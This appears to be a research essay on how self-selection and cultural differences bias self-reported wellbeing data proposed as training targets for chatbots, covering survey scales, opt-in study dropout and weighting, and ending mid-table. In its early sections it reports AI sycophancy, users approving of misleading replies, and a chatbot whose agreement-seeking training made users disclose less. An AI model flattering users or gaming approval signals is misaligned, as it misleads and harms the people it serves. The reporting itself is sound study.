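# Self-selection and cultural comparability in data used to learn human welfare

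## Learning human welfare from what people report

Psychologists, economists and statistical offices measure wellbeing mainly by asking people about it. Respondents say how satisfied they are with their lives, or how happy or worried they felt the day before, usually by picking a number on a scale. Some AI researchers now want developers to use such answers to evaluate chatbots and, in time, to train them. One model would learn from the answers to estimate human welfare, which here means how well a person's life goes for that person. Developers would then adjust a second system until it scores well on the estimate. An estimate used this way is called a learned welfare target.

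Self-reported welfare data has two problems long familiar to survey researchers. The first is self-selection, which means that people who join a study, or who keep answering, may differ from people who do not. The second is cultural comparability, since a 7 from a respondent in Japan may not express the same state as a 7 from a respondent in Mexico. Survey researchers correct for both problems where they can and accept the error that remains. But a system trained on the answers also acts on them, and its actions affect people who never answered the survey.

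### Why approval is a poor guide

Most chatbots learn how to behave from a different kind of human judgement. A large language model first learns to predict text. People then compare its responses and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts these judgements, and use its scores to train the language model further. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, add that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications, though human feedback is still central.

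The method works well when a person can tell at once whether a response was good, as with code that runs, but advice about life is harder to judge. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and perhaps correct, and a rater who sees a single exchange will tend to like it. Over several weeks, the same reply can delay an honest look at the situation, and no single comparison captures that harm.

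There is some evidence that what people approve of can differ from what benefits them. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions against their values. In feedback data from Claude's users, conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. The finding concerns potential harm judged from transcripts, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, they found that a single conversation with a flattering model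 made people less willing to take responsibility.

In the most direct test so far of whether AI advice improves wellbeing, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about matters such as their health. The researchers asked about their wellbeing right after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Three quarters said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing did not improve.

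### The proposal to follow up

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that developers optimize for long-term wellbeing. They define wellbeing as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period, rather than how much it lifts their mood. These outcomes include less regret, steady progress towards goals and better relationships.

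To measure these, a provider would contact consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. It would use their answers first for evaluation, and as training signals only "where validated". For study-level evaluation, Anderson and colleagues propose established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale, plus questions about the particular decision the user was facing.

Training on such answers is difficult because a conversation may contain dozens of replies, while the follow-up gives a single assessment of them all, weeks later. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues sketch several ways around it. The least demanding is to score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to take another person's perspective, although someone must first check that these markers predict outcomes that matter.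 A more demanding method is to train a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as a stand-in reward. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out for the user, which requires outcome labels gathered over time.

The value model is trained on data from users who replied to the follow-up, then used to score conversations with all users. If the users who replied are unusual, the scores for those who didn't reply will reflect the repliers' peculiarities.

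Anderson and colleagues anticipate the objection that follow-ups "can be biased, sparse, and domain-specific", and that collecting them at scale invites surveillance. They concede that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which are plentiful and also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits the result. They ask for minimal, opt-in signals that protect privacy, with explicit evaluation protocols, so that the trade-offs are at least visible.

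Slingshot AI trained Ash, its chatbot for mental health support, on users' behaviour rather than on changes in depression symptoms measured by questionnaire. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the questionnaire is a burden and that people who drop out bias the results, whereas the software logs return visits automatically. The developers trained on a mix of behavioural signals, with return visits as the long-run outcome. In simulated conversations, rewarding user agreement alone achieved 95% of the mix's gain in predicted retention. Policies optimized for agreement and appreciation also reduced the signs of distress in users' messages, but the messages got shorter, and the developers attributed the reduction in distress signals to users disclosing less.

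The reply by Anderson and colleagues is a good argument against using retention as a target. Zhu and colleagues defend retention because heavier users of Ash show more improvement on the depression questionnaire, but that association can only come from users who filled it in. Anderson and colleagues say little about bias in the follow-ups themselves. An opt-in design makes people select themselves twice, once when they choose the mode and again when they choose to answer. A follow-up validated on volunteers in one country may also fail in others.

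Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They call for studies that follow users over time and collect both self-reports and observed data on mood, loneliness and emotional satisfaction. Since such data are hard to gather on a large scale, they also want short-term measures that predict long-term flourishing, such as immediate changes in a user's sense of autonomy or competence. Researchers would have to check these measures against long-term reports, so the measures would still depend on the same respondents.

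### What models have learned from so far

Researchers have trained and tested models on data about wellbeing, though mostly on narrower data. The utilitarianism part of the 2020 ETHICS dataset has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, ranked by which is more pleasant. One pair compares eating an apple that turns out to be sour with eating a laundry detergent pod. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) notes that the labels came from English-speaking crowdworkers in selected countries, and that a second group of workers re-ranked the scenarios so that sets with substantial disagreement could be removed. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes cases in which people differ about what is pleasant, and some of those differences may be cultural.

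In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) moved from text to video. About 13 online workers watched each of some 61,000 short clips without sound and marked which of 27 emotions it evoked. For another dataset of 26,670 clips, workers ranked videos by pleasantness, and the team trained models to turn the rankings into a continuous wellbeing score. The researchers warn that their annotators may not represent a diversity of cultures, and they discourage using the data in deployed systems.

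In both cases people rated a scene they had imagined or watched, not how their own lives were going. The Flourishing AI Benchmark is even further from people's reports about their own lives. It scores language models on seven dimensions, including happiness and life satisfaction, and *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) found that no model reached the threshold of 90 on all seven. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) does use such reports. In that study, models had to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 respondents to the World Values Survey.

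### The questions people answer

The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three co-authors published in 1985, has five statements. The English form, *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), opens with "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and closes with "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 5 to 35. A total of 20 is neutral, and 31 or above is extremely satisfied. Diener points out in *Satisfaction with Life Scale* that the statements leave out particular areas such as health or money. Respondents weigh the parts of their lives as they see fit.

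Large surveys usually have room for only one question about well-being. *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recommends asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" on a scale from 0 to 10. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by answers to a different question, the Cantril ladder. Each year, in most countries, Gallup World Poll interviewers ask about 1,000 people to picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and to say which step they are on. The wording avoids "happiness" and "satisfaction", which makes it easy to translate, according to the World Happiness Report.

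To measure feelings, the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience asks respondents how often they felt each of twelve things over the past four weeks. The list in the World Database of Happiness' *Measures of Happiness* includes "pleasant", "sad", "afraid" and "contented", with answers from 1 (very rarely or never) to 5 (very often or always). Researchers subtract the total for the negative items from the total for the positive ones to get a balance. The OECD prefers a shorter recall period and asks how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday. It restricts that module to surveys of at least 2,000 respondents, because one person's yesterday may have been unusual and only a large sample evens this out. A chatbot provider that wants to learn from a single user's follow-up doesn't have a large sample to average over.

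Experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, removes most of the need to remember past feelings. A phone prompts participants several times a day to report how they feel at that moment. *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Well-Being* (de Vries, Baselmans and Bartels, 2020) reviewed 53 smartphone studies, 30 of which relied on one question about momentary happiness, some variation on "To what extent are you feeling happy?" The top of the scale was 5 in some studies and 100 in others. Half the studies had fewer than about 100 participants, while the largest had 31,302. Among the largest were studies that used the free apps Mappiness, in the United Kingdom, and Track Your Happiness, worldwide. These apps produce opt-in datasets, meaning that participants chose to take part and were not drawn at random from a population.

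### Welfare, life satisfaction and affect

These instruments measure different things, and neither of the main measures, life satisfaction and affect, is welfare by definition. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their own life. Affect covers pleasant and unpleasant feelings, at the moment or recalled over a period. The two can differ. Anderson and colleagues mention a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker who enjoys the cigarette but despises the habit.

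Whether any self-report captures welfare is disputed. The World Happiness Report treats wellbeing as an inner subjective state and says asking people is the only way to know how they feel. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) treats what people feel and think about their lives as one component of wellbeing, alongside income, health, safety and others. Philosophers divide along similar lines. Laukkonen and colleagues sort the theories into four families, in which a good life consists of happiness, of fulfilled desires, of goods such as friendship and knowledge that count whether or not one enjoys them, or of the exercise of virtues and human capacities. On the first view, a report of feelings comes close to capturing welfare itself. On the last two, someone could sincerely report a high score and still lack much of what makes a life go well.

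It is also unclear what people have in mind when they answer. In an experiment with 1,500 British adults, researchers at Lund University found that the ladder question often brings wealth and power to mind. Passing mood seems to be a smaller problem. A well-known 1983 experiment shifted people's judgements of their whole lives by putting them in a good or bad mood, but *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being*, a handbook chapter, reports that later studies generally found only slight effects.

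### Two assumptions

Let *W* be a person's welfare and *Y* the report that the person gives or would give if asked. Let *S* = 1 if the person joins and answers, and *S* = 0 otherwise. A provider wants to know *W* for everybody its system affects, but it has *Y* only for people with *S* = 1. Inferring *W* for everybody from these reports requires two assumptions under any of the four theories of welfare, since even someone who equates welfare with pleasant feeling must rely on volunteers and on numbers.

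The first is that those who answer stand for those who do not. In its simplest form, average welfare is the same in both groups:

E[*W* | *S* = 1] = E[*W* | *S* = 0],

where E[ ] means the average and the bar means "among people with". Suppose half of a chatbot's users end up at 7 on some true scale of welfare and half at 5, so that the average is 6. If 60% of the first half answer the follow-up and 20% of the second, the average among those who answer is 6.5, even though every one of them reported accurately.

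The second assumption is that answers are comparable across languages and cultures, so that two people with the same *W* give the same *Y*, apart from random error. This fails if people in one country avoid the ends of a scale while people in another use them freely, or if a translated word for "satisfied" sets a higher bar than the original. Even a perfect random sample would not prevent this, because the problem arises when people convert *W* into *Y*.

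A provider cannot tell from the reports alone which assumption has failed. A low average from one country may mean that people's lives there go worse, that less happy users were more likely to reply, or that people there rarely give high scores.

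## Who joins and stays in opt-in wellbeing datasets

Some people drop out at each step of contributing to an opt-in dataset. A person needs a suitable phone or watch, and has to hear about the study and agree to take part. They then have to answer the first question and keep answering for weeks, on bad days as well as good ones.

Researchers who advertise for volunteers see only the people who come forward. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that began with a known list of people and recorded who dropped out, and many of those studies are about physical health. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2023) note in *Shedding light on participant selection bias in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) studies* that very little is known about how many people accept an invitation to an experience-sampling study, or how they differ from those who decline.

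### Owning the device

Song, Ashton and colleagues (2025), in their review *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices*, put smartphone ownership in the United States at 85% in 2021. Only about 28% of the population used a wearable health device in 2020, so a study that relies on watches or fitness trackers starts with a much narrower group than one that relies on phones. Researchers often ask people to use a device they already own because it is cheap. Of the 28 studies in the review that reported who owned the devices, 21 used the participants' own.

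*Demographic Imbalances Resulting From the Bring-Your-Own-Device Study Design* (Cho, Yi and colleagues, 2022) covers 15 studies in which participants used their own devices. Four did not report race or ethnicity, and none of the other 11 had a sample that matched the US population. The search was not systematic, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed studies with balanced samples.

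The effect of using people's own devices on who takes part is easier to isolate in All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. The programme recruits heavily from groups that medical research has neglected, and these groups make up more than 80% of its participants. But among participants who shared data from their own Fitbit, 70% were White and non-Hispanic, 4% were Black and 3% were Asian. According to Song and colleagues, the Fitbit group also had more people with degrees and fewer with very low incomes than the programme as a whole. All these people had already agreed to join the programme, so the difference comes from owning a Fitbit and being willing to share its data.

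The Apple Heart & Movement Study is open to adults in the United States who have an iPhone and an Apple Watch. *Understanding activity and physiology at scale* (Truslow, Spillane and colleagues, 2024) describes its first 82,809 participants, who were 72% White and 74% male. Their average age was 39, and 62% had graduated from college. The study has since grown to more than 278,000 people, and *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model on its records to predict health outcomes. *OpenMHC* (2026) presents another dataset for training such models, drawn from 11,894 users of My Heart Counts, an app for heart research. Among users who reported their sex, 77% were men. Only about a third reported their race, and 82% of those were White.

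Truslow and colleagues report steady growth in female recruitment, so women's share of the Apple study has probably risen. But developers who train on wearable data still learn largely from men who could afford the device.

Requiring people to own a particular brand of phone can exclude many of them. The Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in one American community since 1948, asked some participants to track their steps with an Apple Watch, for which they needed an iPhone. *Step Count, Self-reported Physical Activity, and Predicted 5-Year Risk of Atrial Fibrillation* reports that of 3,521 people who came to the research centre, 1,948 had a compatible iPhone and enrolled, of whom 1,185 returned any step data.

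Researchers can remove this barrier by handing out devices, though people still have to agree to use them. American Life in Realtime mails a Fitbit to members of an existing US survey panel recruited by random sampling. Couper and Jäckle (2024) report in *Participation and Selection Bias in the SHARE Accelerometer Study* that, as of April 2023, 64% of the 2,153 panel members who had completed the recruitment survey had consented and 48% had enrolled. Most of those who consented but did not enroll never confirmed their address, so the researchers could not send them a Fitbit.

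The Newark Smartphone Reentry Project had much higher participation. Researchers invited 152 men who had recently left prison and gave them a smartphone to keep, with unlimited calls and data. An app on the phone asked daily questions about emotional wellbeing, work and social contact. Of the men invited, 89% completed the first interview and sent data, and 63% were still taking part after 12 weeks. *Non-participation in smartphone data collection using research apps* (Keusch, Bähr and colleagues, 2022) suggests that men in this situation may have been more inclined to comply. If so, their reports of wellbeing may be too positive, because people who find it hard to refuse may also find it hard to say that they feel bad.

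### Hearing about the study

Where researchers advertise can affect who joins a study as much as whom they accept. The Health eHeart Study, an online study of heart health, accepts any adult with an email address. *Volunteer Participation in the Health eHeart Study* (Guo, Vittinghoff and colleagues, 2017) compared 12,280 of its volunteers with 5,769 participants in a national health survey that represents the US population. Women made up 73% of the volunteers but 52% of the population. This was partly because the American Heart Association had emailed people involved in its Go Red for Women campaign, and only 3% of the volunteers it referred were men. Women were still over-represented when the researchers excluded this group.

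Other differences were larger. Among the volunteers, 73% were college graduates and 4% smoked, compared with 30% and 20% of the population. The volunteers were more likely to describe their health as excellent (17% compared with 10%), but also about twice as likely to have coronary heart disease. An illness gives people a reason to join a study about it, and feeling well may make it easier to take part.

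A small subset of 251 volunteers, 65% of them men, also sent readings from a phone-connected blood pressure cuff. The study therefore had too many women in its questionnaire data and too many men in its device data, so researchers cannot assume that one correction will suit both.

### Agreeing to take part

When researchers recruit through news stories or social media, they rarely know how many people saw the invitation. In 2021, a team at the University of Southern California avoided this problem by mailing invitations to a study of everyday mood and health to 3,000 people across the United States. A marketing firm had supplied each person's age, sex and race. Each envelope contained a $2 bill, and anyone who filled in a short questionnaire would get a $10 gift card. Of the people the letters could reach, 86% did not reply, even to decline, and 6.9% completed the questionnaire.

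The researchers then randomly assigned those who wanted to continue to one of three offers. One was a single 40-minute survey. The others were experience-sampling studies, with three short prompts a day for a week or six a day for two weeks. All 26 eligible people offered the survey accepted. Of the 48 offered an experience-sampling study, 35 (73%) accepted, with no clear difference between the lighter and heavier schedules. The researchers never ran the studies. They told participants at the end that the aim had been to find out who would agree.

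Experience sampling puts some people off, but only 13 people turned down the prompts, while more than 2,500 never answered the letter. Most of the selection happened before people knew how much work the study would involve.

White invitees were more likely than others to reach the end and consent (2.5% against 0.9%), and women were somewhat more likely than men to do so. Among the 202 people who filled in the questionnaire, 40% of those with incomes of at least $75,000 consented, compared with 24% of those with lower incomes. People who were more open to new experiences, or more interested in research on daily feelings, were also more likely to consent. Differences in interest are much harder to correct for than differences in income, because a census doesn't record them.

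Studies that recruit from a survey panel can compare joiners with decliners in more detail, because everyone on the panel has already answered many questions. Keusch, Bähr and colleagues invited 4,293 members of a German panel who owned Android phones to install a research app for six months. The app asked short questions and, with permission, recorded location, activity, app use, and the times of calls and messages. Couper and Jäckle analysed an eight-day study of physical activity within SHARE, a long-running survey of Europeans aged 50 and over. Researchers mailed participants in the study a motion sensor to wear on the thigh. In *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (2025) asked members of a Dutch panel aged 50 and over to download the activity records already on their phones and donate them.

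| Study | People at the start | Agreed | Provided data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German research app | 4,293 | 14.5% installed the app | 10.8% provided every type of data at least once | Keusch and colleagues (2022) |
| SHARE motion sensor, ten countries | 4,345 | 54% | 20% for at least one day, 12% for all eight | Couper and Jäckle |
| Dutch data donation | 2,086 | 29% were willing | 12% | Keusch and colleagues (2025) |

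In the Dutch study, 91% of people had a compatible phone, so lack of a device explains little of the loss. In SHARE, some of the loss after consent occurred because the researchers had only 50 sensors per country and the pandemic cut the fieldwork short. Couper and Jäckle estimate that if everyone who consented had received a sensor, about 26% of the original group would have worn it for all eight days.

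In the German study, people in their fifties and early sixties were 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to install the app than the youngest group. People with a post-secondary degree were about six points more likely to take part than those with only primary schooling, and German citizens were five to seven points more likely to do so than non-citizens. Women were slightly less likely than men to install the app, the reverse of the pattern in the American mailing. In SHARE, 62% of people who had used the internet in the past week consented to wear the sensor, compared with 41% of those who had not, although wearing it required no internet skills.

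Consent in SHARE also varied by country, from 34% in Czechia to 70% in Poland. Country was the only characteristic that predicted participation at every stage, though at the later stages this partly reflects how the researchers designed the sample. When consent rates differ this much, the volunteers in each country may be unusual to different degrees, so a difference in average wellbeing between countries may partly reflect who joined.

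### Staying in the study

Many people who install a research app stop using it within days. In *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies*, Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2020) pooled the records of eight American app studies with 109,914 participants. The studies covered depression, asthma, heart disease and other conditions, and five also took people without the condition. The researchers counted the days between each participant's first and last completed task during the first 12 weeks. The median ranged from 2 to 26 days across the studies, and the midpoint of the eight medians was 5.5 days.

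Some groups stayed longer:

- Participants aged 60 and over stayed for a median of 7 days, compared with 2 to 3 days for those under 50.
- People who had the condition under study stayed for 13 days, and people without it for 6.
- In two studies, people whose clinician had referred them stayed for 44 days, and people who had found the study themselves for 4.
- The one study that paid its participants had the longest median, at 26 days.

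The last comparison is weak evidence about payment, because the study that paid participants was also a randomised trial for people with depression, and either the payment or the trial could have kept people involved. Sex made no difference to how long people stayed. Black, Hispanic and Asian participants, already scarce at the start, made up a larger share of the least active groups than of the most active ones. *Digital health interventions for all* lists other predictors of dropout that earlier research found, including less education, lower socioeconomic status and poorer health at the start.

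Dropout can make an unbalanced sample more unbalanced, as Truslow and colleagues found in the first year of the Apple study. In SHARE, Couper and Jäckle found that most of the bias appeared when people consented and stayed at about the same level afterwards. The length of the commitment may explain the difference. SHARE asked for eight days from people who had taken part in earlier rounds of the survey, while the Apple study asks for years from people who have just signed up in an app.

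People also tend to stop answering questions before they stop sending other data. In the Apple study, about 70% of participants answered a short monthly survey about stress at first, but only 32% did so after a year, when 72% were still sending some data. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns* describes a depression study with 614 participants in several countries. Of those who stopped completing surveys after eight weeks, 45% went on sharing Fitbit data, for 42 weeks on average.

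Researchers can have long records of steps, sleep and heart rate from people who have stopped reporting how they feel. A developer could train a model to estimate the missing answers from the sensor data. But the model would have to learn from people who kept answering, and the link between sensor data and feelings may be different for those who stopped.

The chatbot follow-ups that Anderson and colleagues propose could get even fewer replies than the Apple study, whose volunteers had signed up for research lasting years. Chatbot users who came for advice have less reason to answer.

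### Differences in wellbeing itself

Volunteers differ from other people in age, education, race and income, but these differences don't show whether they are happier or unhappier. A sample with too many graduates can still have about the right average life satisfaction if graduates and others report similar satisfaction. The average can also be wrong in a sample that matches the census exactly, if only people who were feeling well enough joined. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how the people who declined felt, and few studies have this information.

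SHARE members had answered questions about their lives before they were offered a sensor, so those who consented can be compared with those who did not. Of the members who said they were often happy with life, 58% consented, compared with 51% of those who were sometimes happy and 48% of those who were rarely or never happy. Consent varied more with energy, from 64% of people who often felt full of energy to 37% of those who never did. It differed little between people with signs of depression (52%) and those without (55%).

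Once people had received the sensor, happiness no longer predicted whether they wore it. But people with signs of depression were less likely to wear it for the full eight days (43%, compared with 51% of the rest).

These comparisons do not adjust for other traits, and happier people may consent more often partly because they are younger or healthier. Energy still predicted consent after Couper and Jäckle adjusted for such traits, but their final model did not include happiness. For a developer who only wants a population's average wellbeing, the unadjusted gap is the relevant one because it distorts the average whatever its cause. The adjusted gap matters for correcting that distortion, because weighting on age and health can remove the gap if those traits explain all of it.

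Gaps of this kind need not distort a sample much. Across the health, lifestyle and other measures that Couper and Jäckle examined, the share of people in a given category differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between those who consented and the full group. Some differences were much larger. People who were rarely or never active were underrepresented by 9 points among those who wore the sensor for all eight days.

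The German app study found even less sign of selection on wellbeing. Panel members had earlier rated how far they felt part of society, from 1 (excluded) to 10 (included), and those who installed the app had given much the same ratings as the full group. The differences in personality were not statistically significant either. The clear differences were in behaviour. People who used no social media were under-represented by 8 percentage points among those who installed the app, and people without work were under-represented by 6 points among those who provided every type of data. Feeling included is only one part of wellbeing, but on this measure a participation rate below one in six produced little bias.

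The questionnaire in the American mailing included the Cantril ladder and a question about current mood. The researchers don't list either among the traits that predict consent, but with 202 people they could have missed a small difference. The comparison also leaves out the 93% of invited people who never filled in the questionnaire, so nobody knows how they would have answered.

In health studies, volunteers mostly seem to be doing better than average. The Dutch data donors reported better health and fewer limitations than the full sample. In UK Biobank, a British health study with half a million volunteers, about 48,000 people came back for a brain and body scan. Couper and Jäckle cite research that found these people were healthier than the other volunteers on a range of measures, including mental health.

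In the Apple study, however, 26% of participants reported depression and 24% an anxiety disorder, and Pratap and colleagues found that people stay longer in studies of a condition they have. A study advertised as being about mood could attract people who struggle with their mood, while one about fitness could attract energetic people. The direction of the error probably depends on the topic, so a developer can't assume that volunteers always make a population look happier than it is.

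### Missing the bad moments

The depression study offers the closest evidence on whether people who feel worse answer less. When the researchers grouped participants by how regularly they took part, the least active group had the most severe depression, scoring 4 points higher on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24. They also took almost four hours longer to respond to a survey notification. They were about five years younger than the most active group, which may explain part of the difference, since younger people drop out more regardless of depression.

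This is consistent with the finding that ill people stay longer, because the two studies compared different groups. Pratap and colleagues compared people who had a condition with people who did not, whereas the depression study compared milder and more severe cases. Having depression may give someone a reason to join a study of it and stay, but severe depression makes it harder to keep answering.

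Both findings are about differences between people, but experience sampling can also be biased within one person, who may answer when calm and ignore the phone when upset. Suppose someone is in a good mood at 70% of prompts and a bad mood at the rest, and answers 80% of the prompts in a good mood but only 50% in a bad one. Their record will show a good mood in 79% of answers. Recruiting a more representative group would not help, because each person's record would still overstate how often they were in a good mood.

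It is hard to test whether mood affects which prompts people answer, since a missed prompt leaves no record of mood. Researchers can check whether a bad mood at one prompt predicts silence at the next, but moods can change within hours. They can also ask people afterwards about the prompts they missed, but those answers depend on memory.

Many studies don't report enough for readers to judge how serious self-selection is. Of the 53 smartphone studies of wellbeing that de Vries and colleagues reviewed, 37 reported how many participants dropped out and only 25 reported what share of prompts people answered overall. The studies often left out the reasons for missed prompts.

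Researchers could analyse who declined in the panel studies, but those studies did not record momentary feelings. Mappiness and Track Your Happiness do record them, but they rely on volunteers, and Keusch and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to analyse who declined. The apps can show how the same person's mood differs between work and leisure, at least at the moments when that person answers, but they are a poor guide to how happy a population is.

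A chatbot provider would be better placed than the makers of these apps to study who doesn't respond, because it would know which users had ignored a follow-up and could compare their earlier conversations with those of users who replied. It still would not know how life had gone for the users who didn't reply.

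## How self-selection distorts estimates and what weighting can repair

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) works out how far a large number of replies, such as a provider with millions of users might collect, can make up for the people who never reply. The answer depends on the correlation between whether people reply and what they would report, which most researchers would dismiss as too small to matter.

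### The error in an average

Take a population of *N* people, of whom *n* answer, and let *f* = *n*/*N* be the share who answer. As before, *Y* is a person's report, and *S* is 1 for people who answer and 0 for everybody else. Across the whole population, the average of *S* is *f*, and the average of *S* × *Y* is the sum of all the answers received divided by *N*. The average among people who answer is therefore E[*SY*]/*f*. Subtracting the true average gives the error:

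E[*SY*]/*f* − E[*Y*] = (E[*SY*] − E[*S*]E[*Y*])/*f* = Cov(*S*, *Y*)/*f*

A covariance, written Cov, is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by their standard deviations, which measure how widely each one varies. Since *S* can only be 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Putting this into the equation gives Meng's identity:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The identity is algebraic, so it needs no assumption about why people answered. It covers only the error due to who answers, not mistakes in the answers themselves.

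Suppose 100,000 people volunteer from a population of 10 million, and answers on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2. Then *f* is 0.01 and the middle term is √99, or about 9.95. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 2, or about 0.1 points. A random sample of *m* people has a typical error of 2/√*m*, which is also 0.1 when *m* is 400. The estimate from the 100,000 volunteers is therefore about as accurate as one from 400 random respondents, so the effective sample size is about 400.

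A small difference in joining rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005 between joining and people's answers. Suppose half the population would answer 8 and the other half 4, so the true average is 6. If 1.05% of the happier half and 0.95% of the other half join, the correlation is 0.005 and the volunteers average 6.1. If the rates are 1.5% and 0.5%, the correlation is 0.05 and the volunteers average 7. A correlation of 0.05 is often called weak, but here it means an error of one point, which is what a researcher could expect from about 4 random respondents. Even if only the happier half joined, with the overall rate still at 1%, the correlation would be just 0.1, because so few people join.

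The usual margin of error doesn't include the error from self-selection. It shrinks as the number of answers grows, and with 100,000 answers it is about 0.012 points either way, while the volunteers' average is 0.1 points from the true average. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't help much. If both halves of the population joined at twice the rate, the volunteers would still average 6.1. Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation between whether people join and how they would answer close to zero, typically around 0.0003 in a population of 10 million.

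Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because it leaves out everyone who didn't respond. Meng could estimate it for the 2016 US presidential election because the result later showed how people had voted. In a large online survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Meng roughly guessed that all the polls of the final weeks reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, an estimate from their answers was about as accurate as one from 400 randomly chosen people.

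### A quarter of a million answers a week

Official vaccination records allowed a similar check in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) examined a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, with about 75,000 per wave. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of US adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. The paper estimates that the 250,000 weekly Facebook responses were equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, so a random sample of nine would have a typical error of about 17 points.

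Both surveys began with random samples, but few people replied. Household Pulse had response rates of 6.6% to 7.8% (Andridge, 2023, *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*). On a typical day, only 0.5% to 1.5% of invited Facebook users responded. The Facebook team weighted its data by age and sex. The Census Bureau also weighted by education and race, but Household Pulse still had a 14-point error. Andridge suspects that people opposed to vaccination avoided surveys about the pandemic, and that some of them distrusted a survey from the government.

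The vaccine surveys got the trend wrong as well as the level, although researchers sometimes trust a volunteer sample to show changes over time even when they accept that its level is wrong. Meng's identity suggests one reason for the error in the trend. The standard deviation of vaccination status is about 0.22 when 5% of people are vaccinated and 0.5 when half are. The same correlation therefore produces more than twice the error later in the campaign, and the extra error looks like faster progress.

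For wellbeing there is no official count to reveal such an error afterwards. Researchers have to reason about why people take part.

### Why people take part

The simplest case is selection on recorded traits. In the Health eHeart Study, 73% of the volunteers were college graduates, compared with 30% of the population. Suppose graduates average 7.0 on life satisfaction and other people 6.5. The true average is then 6.65, while the volunteers average 6.87. A researcher who knows the population's share of graduates can give each graduate in the sample a weight of 0.41 (0.30/0.73) and everyone else a weight of 2.59 (0.70/0.27). The weighted average matches the true 6.65, provided that graduates who join are as satisfied on average as graduates who don't, and likewise for everyone else.

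Weighting on recorded traits can't fully correct for selection on unrecorded ones. People with more free time may be both more satisfied and more willing to join, but a census doesn't record free time. If the volunteers in each education group are 0.3 points more satisfied than their group as a whole, the weighted average is 6.95 when the true average is 6.65, and researchers can't detect the error from the data. If they suspected that free time mattered, they could fix this by measuring it among the volunteers and in a representative survey, then weighting on it too.

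Adding questions helps much less when wellbeing itself affects who joins. Two people may have the same age, income, health and free time, but one joins because life is going well while the other feels too low to take part. Weighting on recorded traits can then reduce the error only to the extent that those traits predict wellbeing.

Real studies probably mix all of these. In the SHARE motion-sensor study, for example, energy still predicted consent after adjusting for other traits. Feeling energetic is close to feeling well, so selection on energy is hard to separate from selection on wellbeing.

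### Do associations survive?

Many researchers care less about average wellbeing than about how wellbeing varies with circumstances, for example whether richer people are more satisfied. A common defence of volunteer data is that it gives roughly correct estimates of these associations even when its averages are wrong. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality*, which compares online workers with a panel recruited to represent US adults, mentions researchers who make this kind of argument.

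The defence is sound if joining depends on income alone. Volunteers are then richer than the population, but they are as satisfied as everyone else at their income level, so the comparison between rich and poor is correct. The defence can fail if satisfaction also affects who joins. The table shows an invented population in which income and happiness are unrelated.

| Income | Mood | People | Share who join | Volunteers |
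|---|---|---|---|---|
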